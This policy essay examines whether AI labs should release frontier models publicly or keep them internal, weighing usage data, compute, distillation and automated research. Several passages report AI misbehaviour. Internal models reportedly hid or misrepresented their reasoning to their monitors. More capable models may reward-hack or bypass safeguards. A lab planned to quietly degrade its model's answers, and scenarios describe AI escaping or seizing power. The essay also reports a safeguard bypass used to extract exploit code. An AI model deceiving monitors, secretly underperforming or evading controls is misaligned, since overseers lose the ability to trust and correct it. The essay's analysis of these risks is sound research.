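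The launch immediately produced feedback that Anthropic had not obtained, or had not acted on, before. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective for some AI research without telling the user, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the launch, reports that there was a public backlash and that Anthropic then quickly reversed course. Willison was objecting to a published description of the policy, one day after the launch, so Anthropic could probably have provoked much the same reaction by publishing the plan without releasing the model.

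On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Because the order also covered employees, a lab can't rely on staff use to escape such controls.

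The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that even the company's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

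Anthropic might have learned of this bypass without a public launch, since Amazon's cloud division was already a Glasswing partner. Anthropic, two governments and several outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, but more testers can always find something new. Public use seems more valuable for finding harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Many of these requests were everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, which a partner limited to cybersecurity would have had no reason to ask.

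Even here, the lab may be able to run the classifier over old conversations with its public models and count how many harmless questions it would have blocked. This wouldn't show how people rephrase a question after a refusal, but it could reveal many of the classifier's mistakes before launch.

Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for at least 30 days to study attempts to defeat the safeguards, and acknowledged that this requirement had real drawbacks with customers. A lab that releases a riskier model may therefore collect better records of abuse but drive away some of the businesses whose work it most wants to see.

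### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's limited release was much shorter. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. In a memo quoted by Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he called this approach "not our preferred long term model". The preview began two days later with around 20 companies that the government had approved to take part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune noted that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, unlike the order Anthropic had received.

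OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons why the company agreed. It thought this was the quickest route to a wide release, and it accepted that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It wanted to learn from the partners whether legitimate users could work normally under the new safeguards. If a classifier flags possible misuse, OpenAI can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, which delays some harmless work. Twenty companies can report many such delays, but they won't represent everyone who later uses the model.

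OpenAI had already looked for weaknesses without any outside users. It had its own models search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a powerful AI processor. Hired experts also attacked the model before and during the preview.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government approved a public launch on 7 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered the release on 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days. OpenAI lost little data because GPT-5.5 was still on sale, and the episode doesn't show what a lab would lose by keeping a model in limited release for a year.

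A longer delay could matter more. A presidential order in June asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release. GPT-5.6 was public for eight weeks before OpenAI began offering Astra to selected organisations. Delaying GPT-5.6's release by another 30 days would have cut that period by more than half.

### Smaller models for the public

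By December 2026, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra were all public, but what people could use depended on what they paid. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's help page, people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans get Luna, the smallest.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how it trained Luna, but labs often make small models by distilling larger ones. A million output tokens cost $30 from Sol and $6 from Luna. If the prices reflect the cost of computing, the processors that serve one Sol user could serve five Luna users who each generate as much output. A lab with few processors to spare can therefore reach many more people with a small model.

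Developers can collect the same range of everyday questions by releasing a small model as by releasing a large one. They can also find faults that both models learned from the same training, such as flattery. But people give a weak model easier work or give up on it sooner, and its logs aren't on-policy data for the stronger model.

A distilled version would also not reveal faults that depend on greater ability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was riskier than its predecessor mainly because it could do more and people used it in new ways, even though it seemed safer in tests of its inclinations. A distilled version too weak to break out of a sandbox would not have shown that the full model could.

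### Products that hide the model

Mills reported in November that some people foresee the strongest models staying inside AI companies, with outsiders using them only through products for business, science or mathematics. A customer would submit a task and receive a finished result. The lab would write the model's instructions, choose its tools and check the work before handing it over. This arrangement would also make the model harder to distil.

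Claude Security gives an idea of how a developer might get these benefits without a full public release, although it runs on public models. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, businesses used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A company installing a fix in its own software is stronger evidence of quality than a user's thumbs-up, but Anthropic can learn from it only if the contract allows.

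Anthropic's scan of open-source code went further because it produced outside judgements of an unreleased model's work. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. Anthropic learned that the model was good at spotting flaws but tended to overrate their severity, and the people whose code it scanned never needed access to the model. Publishing an unreleased model's mathematical proofs also lets outsiders judge its work without access to it.

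Releasing a model only through a specialized product is an excellent way to measure its performance at a task the lab has already chosen, but a poor way to find new uses. For example, someone who can buy only a code scanner won't discover that the underlying model is good at planning hospital shifts.

### How much of each benefit survives

The table compares each substitute with an immediate public release, assuming the lab keeps selling an older model. The entries are judgements, and those for recruiting are based on the weakest evidence.

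| Benefit | Staff use | Selected partners | Delayed release | Smaller public model | Product without direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Some: mostly code and research | Some: Glasswing allowed only security work | Most, but late: Mythos Preview already had a successor | Most of the variety: free ChatGPT users get Luna | Little beyond the product's own task |
| Failure reports | Many for agents: a few dozen incidents with Mythos Preview | Some: partners measured false alarms, but early trials found no new misbehaviour | Nearly all, but late | Some: shared faults, but not those that need greater ability | Many for work that experts can check: 1,752 verdicts on reported flaws |
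| Training signal | Much for code: Tencent's staff data also helped outside users | Little by default: labs promise not to train on business data | Most, but late | Some: complaints about older models slightly improved newer ones | Some: customers accept or reject finished work, if contracts allow its use |
| Recruits | Probably enough for a small lab: start-ups hired dozens without a product | Probably most, but no direct evidence | Probably nearly all if the delay is short | Probably most at a famous lab, but no direct evidence | Unknown |
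| Investors' confidence | Some: proofs show ability but not sales | Some: Mozilla's results and paying partners | Most if short: Anthropic raised $81.3 billion after its June suspension | Much if it sells well, but it hides the best model's ability | Much if it sells well, but no lab has tested this with a secret model |

A lab can combine these substitutes. If it monitors staff use, lets partners try the model on all their work and sells a cheaper model to everyone else, it should keep most of the first three benefits. It would still miss uses of the strong model that the public might discover but its staff and partners didn't think of. It would also risk losing customers to a rival that sells something better, and only a short delay does much to prevent that.

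### What everyone else loses

The comparison so far covers only benefits to the lab, but *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, considers the benefits to society. It recommends against delaying public release unless a lab also slows its development and internal use of AI. The post was written in a personal capacity and appeared on AI Futures Notes, a secondary blog of the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

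The reasoning starts from a repeated cycle in which a lab uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, then releases that successor and uses it to build the next. If one of these systems eventually has the ability and desire to seize power, a safety check just before its public release would come too late. Its goals would depend heavily on the earlier AI that helped make it, so the mistake would already have happened inside the lab. The system might also appear safe in tests, argue successfully for its own release, or escape.

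A delay also gives voters and officials less time to understand what AI can do, and it leaves a few people at one company with sole use of the most powerful systems. Outside researchers lose the chance to study the best models and use them for safety work. The author accepts that giving selected partners access can provide some of the benefits of release but guesses that it "misses out on most" of them. In a footnote, the author suggests that a lab should publicly release a model nearly capable of automating AI research before using it for that research.

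Glasswing offers some evidence against the guess about partners. By fixing flaws, 50 organisations make software safer for billions of people who never use Mythos. Anthropic also credits the project with starting wide discussion of AI and cybersecurity among companies and governments, so people learned something about the model's abilities without access to it. But partners who may use a model only for security can't spread its other benefits, and Anthropic chose the partners. Of the author's concerns, concentrated power is therefore the hardest to address with a limited release.

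Like OpenAI's social argument for iterative deployment, this argument gives a lab little selfish reason to release anything. The author even thinks that speeding up AI research at other labs is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. If society gains more from a release than the lab does, a lab that considers only its own interests will release too little or too late. The author worries that some laws make this worse. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety report before they launch a frontier model, which could delay the launch while internal use continues.

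The main objection to public release is that criminals and terrorists would also get the model. The author thinks the risk of a catastrophe from models like Mythos is low and would have released Mythos soon after training. For more dangerous future models, the author expects delay to reduce misuse at first but is unsure of its effect over the next one to five years. Early public access lets more people prepare defences, and small steps between public models are easier to adapt to than one large jump. Whether delay helps may also depend on the threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology questions harms defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity questions.

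The misuse objection seems stronger for Mythos Preview than the author allows. In late May, by Anthropic's count, 455 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. An immediate release without strong safeguards would have helped attackers find many of them first. That could have done a lot of damage, even if it didn't cause a global catastrophe.

Waiting protects only temporarily, however. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Later that month, Axios reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. A delay is most useful if defenders spend it fixing vulnerabilities. Fable 5 suggests a way to partly resolve the conflict. Most people could use the strong model for most purposes, while classifiers blocked the most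 dangerous uses, though Amazon's bypass showed that such blocks aren't perfect.

### Models that may never be released

By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether some models should ever go on sale. Mills reported on 24 November that some favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. Some insiders believed that researchers could solve the control problems, and several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

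They worried mostly about the models' own behaviour. A more capable model may get better at reward hacking, including by bypassing safeguards, and may become harder to monitor. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources were anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders can't judge how often this happens.

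An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

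Anthropic's reply fits what happened with Mythos Preview, whose worst known incidents occurred during testing and staff use. It also shows why the reason for withholding a model matters. Keeping a model in-house removes most of the risk that criminals will misuse it. But a model that might deceive its supervisors would still be working on the lab's own code, and perhaps on its own successor. A lab worried about deception would have to restrict staff use too, and would lose much of the feedback that makes internal deployment a good substitute for release.

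## What a release costs the lab's research

A lab may hold back even a model it considers safe, because a release can slow its own research or help its rivals. Processors used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. Competitors who can query the model can copy it, use it in their own AI research, and build products with it that the lab might have built first.

### Computing power

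Labs train and serve models on largely the same chips, so a chip can serve customers during the day and run an experiment overnight. Reinforcement learning has made the two jobs more alike, because the model has to generate many long attempts at a task, much as it generates answers for customers. But the largest training runs need many thousands of chips on one fast network, while a lab can serve customers from smaller or older sites.

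Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run the labs' models for some customers on processors the labs don't control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting these processors would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute totals by roughly 25% each. Sales through these companies take less computing power away from the labs' research than direct sales do.

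Anthropic's prospectus provides the best recent figures on how a lab splits compute between research and serving customers. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute bill went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to tell the public how it allocates compute. It estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute during one week in July, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research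 Compute in July* (2026).

OpenAI's total computing power is better known than how the company divides it among different uses. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had at least a million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

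Final training runs need surprisingly little compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A million H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform that many operations in about three days. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress in AI, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

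Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the reason: without compute, researchers can't find out which of their ideas work. One version of the argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress on algorithms depends on research labour *L* and research compute *C*:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

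If a lab uses 70% of its processors for research and 30% for customers, a launch that raises the customers' share to 35% cuts research compute by about 7% and slows progress by about 3%. Over six months, the lab would lose roughly six days of progress. If it instead stopped serving customers altogether, its research would go about 17% faster. These figures assume that labour stays fixed. If AI agents that need the same processors do much of the labour, the loss from the launch is larger and approaches 7%. The exponents used here are also rough guesses, so the figures show only the approximate size of the loss.

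### Shortages and rationing

A release hurts a lab's research most when the lab can't rent processors to replace the ones serving users. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in May estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The hourly price of a processor had risen by about 30% that year. Labs responded partly by rationing. For example, OpenAI limited users to 50 or 200 Astra messages a week, depending on their plan, and Moonshot paused new Kimi subscriptions.

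The shortage may have been easing by early December, when The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, a lab can replace the processors its customers use by paying the market price, and a launch will use up research money more than it delays research.

### Whether revenue buys the processors back

A launch can take compute from research even if labs decide long in advance how much research will get, because a lab that didn't plan to release a model could have planned to give those processors to research. The plans also change quickly. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

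A better objection is that customers pay for more processors than it takes to serve them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than five dollars. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, about 13 days of growth would replace the compute taken by a launch that used 5% of the company's total.

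A lab with enough money can even rent a competitor's processors. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built, and part of Colossus 2. The two largest labs probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could outbid many other users.

However, labs can't always turn revenue into more processors quickly. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson uses Anthropic's case to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. If the limit is chips, power or buildings, another billion dollars will add few processors in the quarter it arrives. Labs can also spend investors' money before they earn any from customers. OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026, well above its earlier forecast.

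Investors still expect customers to pay for compute eventually. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, and covering them "requires revenue from end customers", according to a source quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Its compute commitments also grew fast. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put them at $518 billion, and a month later Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, although the two totals may not cover the same contracts.

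So a release probably takes some compute away from research for the first few months and gives back more over the following years. This is clearly true of selling products in general, but less clear for any single model, because the figure of five dollars per dollar is an average across everything Anthropic sells. A lab that withholds a new model but keeps selling its older one loses only the extra revenue the new one would have earned.

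Some people want labs to serve more customers because doing so takes compute away from research. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log what their processors do and slow AI development by shifting them to other work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. The proposal would work well at first, but customers who get more compute pay more. The lab could spend that income on more processors, so regulators would have to keep limiting research's share.

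### How much a rival gains by distillation

According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. It is one of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling the model. At OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, $30 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $3 million. Price therefore does little to protect a lab from distillation by a company that would otherwise spend far more on research.

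Useful distillation can take much less. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, which would cost $120,000 at the same price. Epoch AI compared R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on its answers. The sizes below count only the parameters, or weights, that a model uses for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
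|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter copy kept almost all of R1's ability on easier problems but much less on harder ones. A rival can therefore gain a great deal from distillation if it wants a cheap model for routine work, but less if it wants to match the frontier.

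Evidence on how distillation affects broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI probably distilled GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from GPT-5. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does considerably worse on some tests. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of a leading lab's compute could compete as if it had two fifths.

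A follower that distills a released model still has to build environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning, which models usually need to reason well across many kinds of task. A new training run might take three months, during which the leader also makes progress. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, estimates that open competitors need 6 to 12 months to reach the frontier. If they can start only when a model goes on sale, a lab that first uses it privately for six months would have it 12 to 18 months before they catch up.

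That calculation depends on nobody else releasing an equally good model. If OpenAI and Anthropic have similar models and OpenAI sells its, Anthropic gains little protection by withholding Claude, because a follower can distil OpenAI's model instead. Withholding a model therefore protects a lab most when the model is far ahead of everything already on sale, including the lab's own older models.

A release can help rivals even if they never copy the model's answers. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A lab also reveals what is possible when it announces an unreleased model's results. Competitors learned that a model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge published a computer-checked proof he had found with an unreleased Claude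 model.

### Defences against copying

Labs can limit how many messages each account sends, but a copier can open more accounts. At 200 messages a week, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint could have collected 16 million answers in a little over three weeks. Labs can also detect and ban groups of accounts that send similar prompts. They will miss some copiers, and if they make detection stricter, they will ban more real customers who send large batches of similar requests.

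Hiding a model's reasoning removes the part of the answer most useful for training another reasoning model, but it also makes it harder for users to check the model's work. Fable 5 also uses a classifier to route suspected distillation requests to a weaker Claude. This protects the stronger model only if the classifier detects the request, which is difficult when a copier asks ordinary questions about law or programming.

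Withholding the model, or giving it only to selected customers, is the surest defence against distillation. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons followers may struggle to keep up. It is also the most expensive defence, because a lab that does it for long loses the sales that pay for research.

### Rivals who use the model for research

A rival's engineers can benefit from a released model without copying it, by using it to write training code, find bugs or analyse experiments. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models, as part of a deal in which Google supplies compute. If so, Anthropic is helping a competitor's research to get compute for its own.

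The same post estimates that AI lets engineers work 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall figure is much lower because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. A release helps large rivals even less, because they already have good models of their own. If a rival's own model makes its progress 1.15 times as fast and a newly released one would make it 1.2 times as fast, the release speeds that rival up by about 4%, enough to finish a year's work roughly two weeks early. A small lab or university group without a strong model would gain more, but it is less of a threat to the lab that released the model. Stronger models will increase both effects.

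OpenAI and Anthropic contractually forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms, but said it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. These bans are hard to enforce, because a request to speed up a training script looks much the same from a rival lab as from a hospital's data team. A lab with its own frontier model also loses relatively little when another lab cuts it off.

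Anthropic planned to enforce a limit inside Fable 5 by quietly making it worse at some AI research, but abandoned the plan. The plan gave every researcher who used the model a reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. Openly refusing such requests would avoid that problem, but rivals would then know exactly what to rephrase.

Labs find it easier to restrict information than to restrict how their models are used. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". The public can read METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic presumably thinks its rivals would learn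 a lot even from descriptions of its research.

### The case for keeping the best model

In the cases so far, a release helps rivals catch up. Two essays from 2026 argue that releasing a model can also be less profitable than withholding it, even if no rival copies anything.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay from the summer, argues that how labs make money depends on how many of them are near the frontier. If one or two have a long lead, they can sell access to their models at a high markup. If five to seven are level, competition drives the price of access down, and labs earn more from good products built on the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, with a narrow lead. The essay argues that their best move may be to use their strongest models to build software that competitors with older models can't match. Many established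 software companies have old products and slow organisations, so a lab might take their customers. Both labs already compete in products, Anthropic with Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI with the coding tools it added to ChatGPT.

The essay concedes that this strategy would probably destroy the labs' income from selling access to developers, a serious problem for companies trying to attract shareholders. It also reports that Sam Altman rejected the idea that week, saying of such AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." The argument is strongest for a short period of exclusive use, when a lab could launch a product and build a customer base before opening the model to developers.

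Abramovitch makes a more general argument about competitive edges. In trading, a method for spotting mispriced shares is worth most when one firm has it. If a second firm buys and sells on the same information, prices correct sooner and there is less profit for the two of them to divide. Abramovitch proposes that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it. If one holder could earn *V*, then

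$$\text{total for } n \text{ firms} = \frac{V}{n}, \qquad \text{each firm's share} = \frac{V}{n^2}.$$

An edge worth $12 billion to one firm would be worth $6 billion in total if two firms had it, or $3 billion each. If ten firms had it, the total would be $1.2 billion, which is the most a lab could charge the ten of them combined for access. The lab would earn ten times as much by trading on the edge alone.

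The formula is reasonable for trading but fails for most of what customers do with AI. When a second hospital uses a model to plan its shifts, the first hospital's plan is no less useful. If a thousand hospitals each gain $1 million, the total is $1 billion, and the lab can share in it only by selling access. Drug discovery is somewhere in between, because two companies working on different diseases hardly affect each other, but only one can patent a particular molecule.

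Trading revenue also seems less large when compared with the labs' sales. Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with some firms earning as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To replace that by trading, the company would have to win about a third of the industry's revenue, more than the most successful firm earns. But it would only have to replace the revenue that depended on its newest model, which makes the idea less far-fetched.

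There isn't much evidence that labs are doing this. Abramovitch points out that labs already work with trading firms, and that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. The essay mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence uses its own models to trade. The purchase did happen, but one small acquisition doesn't show that a lab plans to replace its sales.

### What labs don't know about their customers' work

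The best answer to both essays is that running a business takes more than a model. A trading firm has market data, fast connections to exchanges, capital, and people who know how a strategy fails. A drug company knows how to run clinical trials and satisfy regulators. A lab that kept its model to itself and entered these fields would start without most of these advantages. If it sells access instead, thousands of specialists can find valuable uses that its own staff wouldn't think of, and the lab takes a share of what they earn.

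Specialists may also build better systems than a lab would, so a lab with an excellent general model can't assume it will win in every field. Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the translation company DeepL, told Big Technology that models built for one purpose can be more accurate, faster and cheaper than general ones. He has an interest in saying this because DeepL sells such a model, but companies do increasingly use software that sends each task to the model that suits it best.

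Labs can acquire some of this expertise. They already pay lawyers and other professionals to grade answers, and they can hire people or buy a company, as Anthropic did with Coefficient Bio. A partnership is often simpler. If a trading advantage is worth more when one firm has it than when ten do, a lab can give one firm exclusive access to a model and share the profits, without learning to trade. A lab can do this in a few very profitable fields, but it would be impractical to negotiate such a deal with every business that now pays for Claude or ChatGPT.

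The specialisation argument is strong for hospitals and banks, where licences, records and trust take years to build. It is weaker for programming tools, because labs employ thousands of programmers who use those tools every day. It is weakest for AI research, where the labs are the specialists and have the processors to run the experiments. AI research is therefore the best field for a frontier lab that wants to keep its best model to itself. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

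## How automated research changes the value of each benefit

AI labs already use AI to improve AI. The more of its research a lab automates, the more it gains from keeping its processors and best model for itself, and the less it may need users and recruits. The strength of these effects depends on how far automation has gone, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to measure.

### What agents already do

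OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures the running time of AI agents in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each day of human work. Before June, their total running time was less than the hours its people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

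By October the median had risen to $2,400 a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Running time is a poor measure of progress because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) also estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. But researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March, so part of the increase may come from choosing better which tasks to delegate.

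Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. In the six months before the September report, more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the first stage of training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

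OpenAI expects two bottlenecks. The first is compute, which already limits progress and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear. The second is whatever work agents do worst, which will take up more of researchers' time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a project takes six days of coding and running experiments and four days of human judgement about what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the six days to half a day, the project takes four and a half days. That is a little over twice as fast, and human judgement takes up almost 90% of the remaining time.

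At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The company weighted tasks by how long they would take people, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

METR spent 11 weeks checking from outside whether all this had sped up Anthropic's progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in a baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR tentatively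 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July, although it agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The labs are therefore deciding whether to release models while AI already speeds up their research considerably but people still make most of the important decisions.

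### The case for working in secret

In 2025 a writer on AI safety suggested three reasons why AI companies weren't already building their best systems in secret. Some founders enjoy building in public. A successful product helps with hiring, because it brings status and reminds people to look at the company's job advertisements. Investors want to see users and revenue grow.

The writer expected these reasons to weaken in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that it soon surpasses people in nearly every field. Founders might change their minds about releasing models if secrecy let them move faster. Hiring would matter less once agents could do increasingly complex work, and user growth would matter less to a company that used its best systems mainly for research. The writer found the effect on fundraising harder to assess.

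The writer estimated that an intelligence explosion could cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and thought $10 billion to $100 billion was a reasonable middle estimate. Private companies have paid for projects in that middle range, such as the Gorgon gas project, on which Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell spent $54 billion. An AI company could also keep selling weaker models, or offer limited access to stronger ones in industries such as finance, where a little extra thinking can be worth a lot.

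These sums now look too small for a lab at the frontier. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 alone falls within the middle range, and Anthropic's commitments exceed it several times over, although both figures include processors used to serve customers. Fundraising is therefore a bigger obstacle to secrecy than it seemed in 2025.

The writer also considered several objections. Training a powerful model might require interactions with customers, in which case the lab would have to offer them an up-to-date model. Employees might leak the secret, foreign spies might discover it, and satellites can photograph the data centres. The writer replied that agents could replace many of the people who might talk, that a company can monitor everything an agent does and erase its memory, and that a data centre full of research agents looks much like one serving customers. The writer didn't explain how a lab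 would manage without customers' data. The writer concluded that a secret intelligence explosion was somewhat unlikely, but plausible and worrying.

One critic doubted there would be a sudden jump worth hiding. Several companies are likely to make similar progress, and slightly weaker models are often cheap and good enough. If so, keeping a model secret would give its owner a smaller advantage and cost the owner more in lost sales.

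### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard similar arguments when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One question was whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government intervention.

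The most common reasons came up in the following numbers of interviews:

| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
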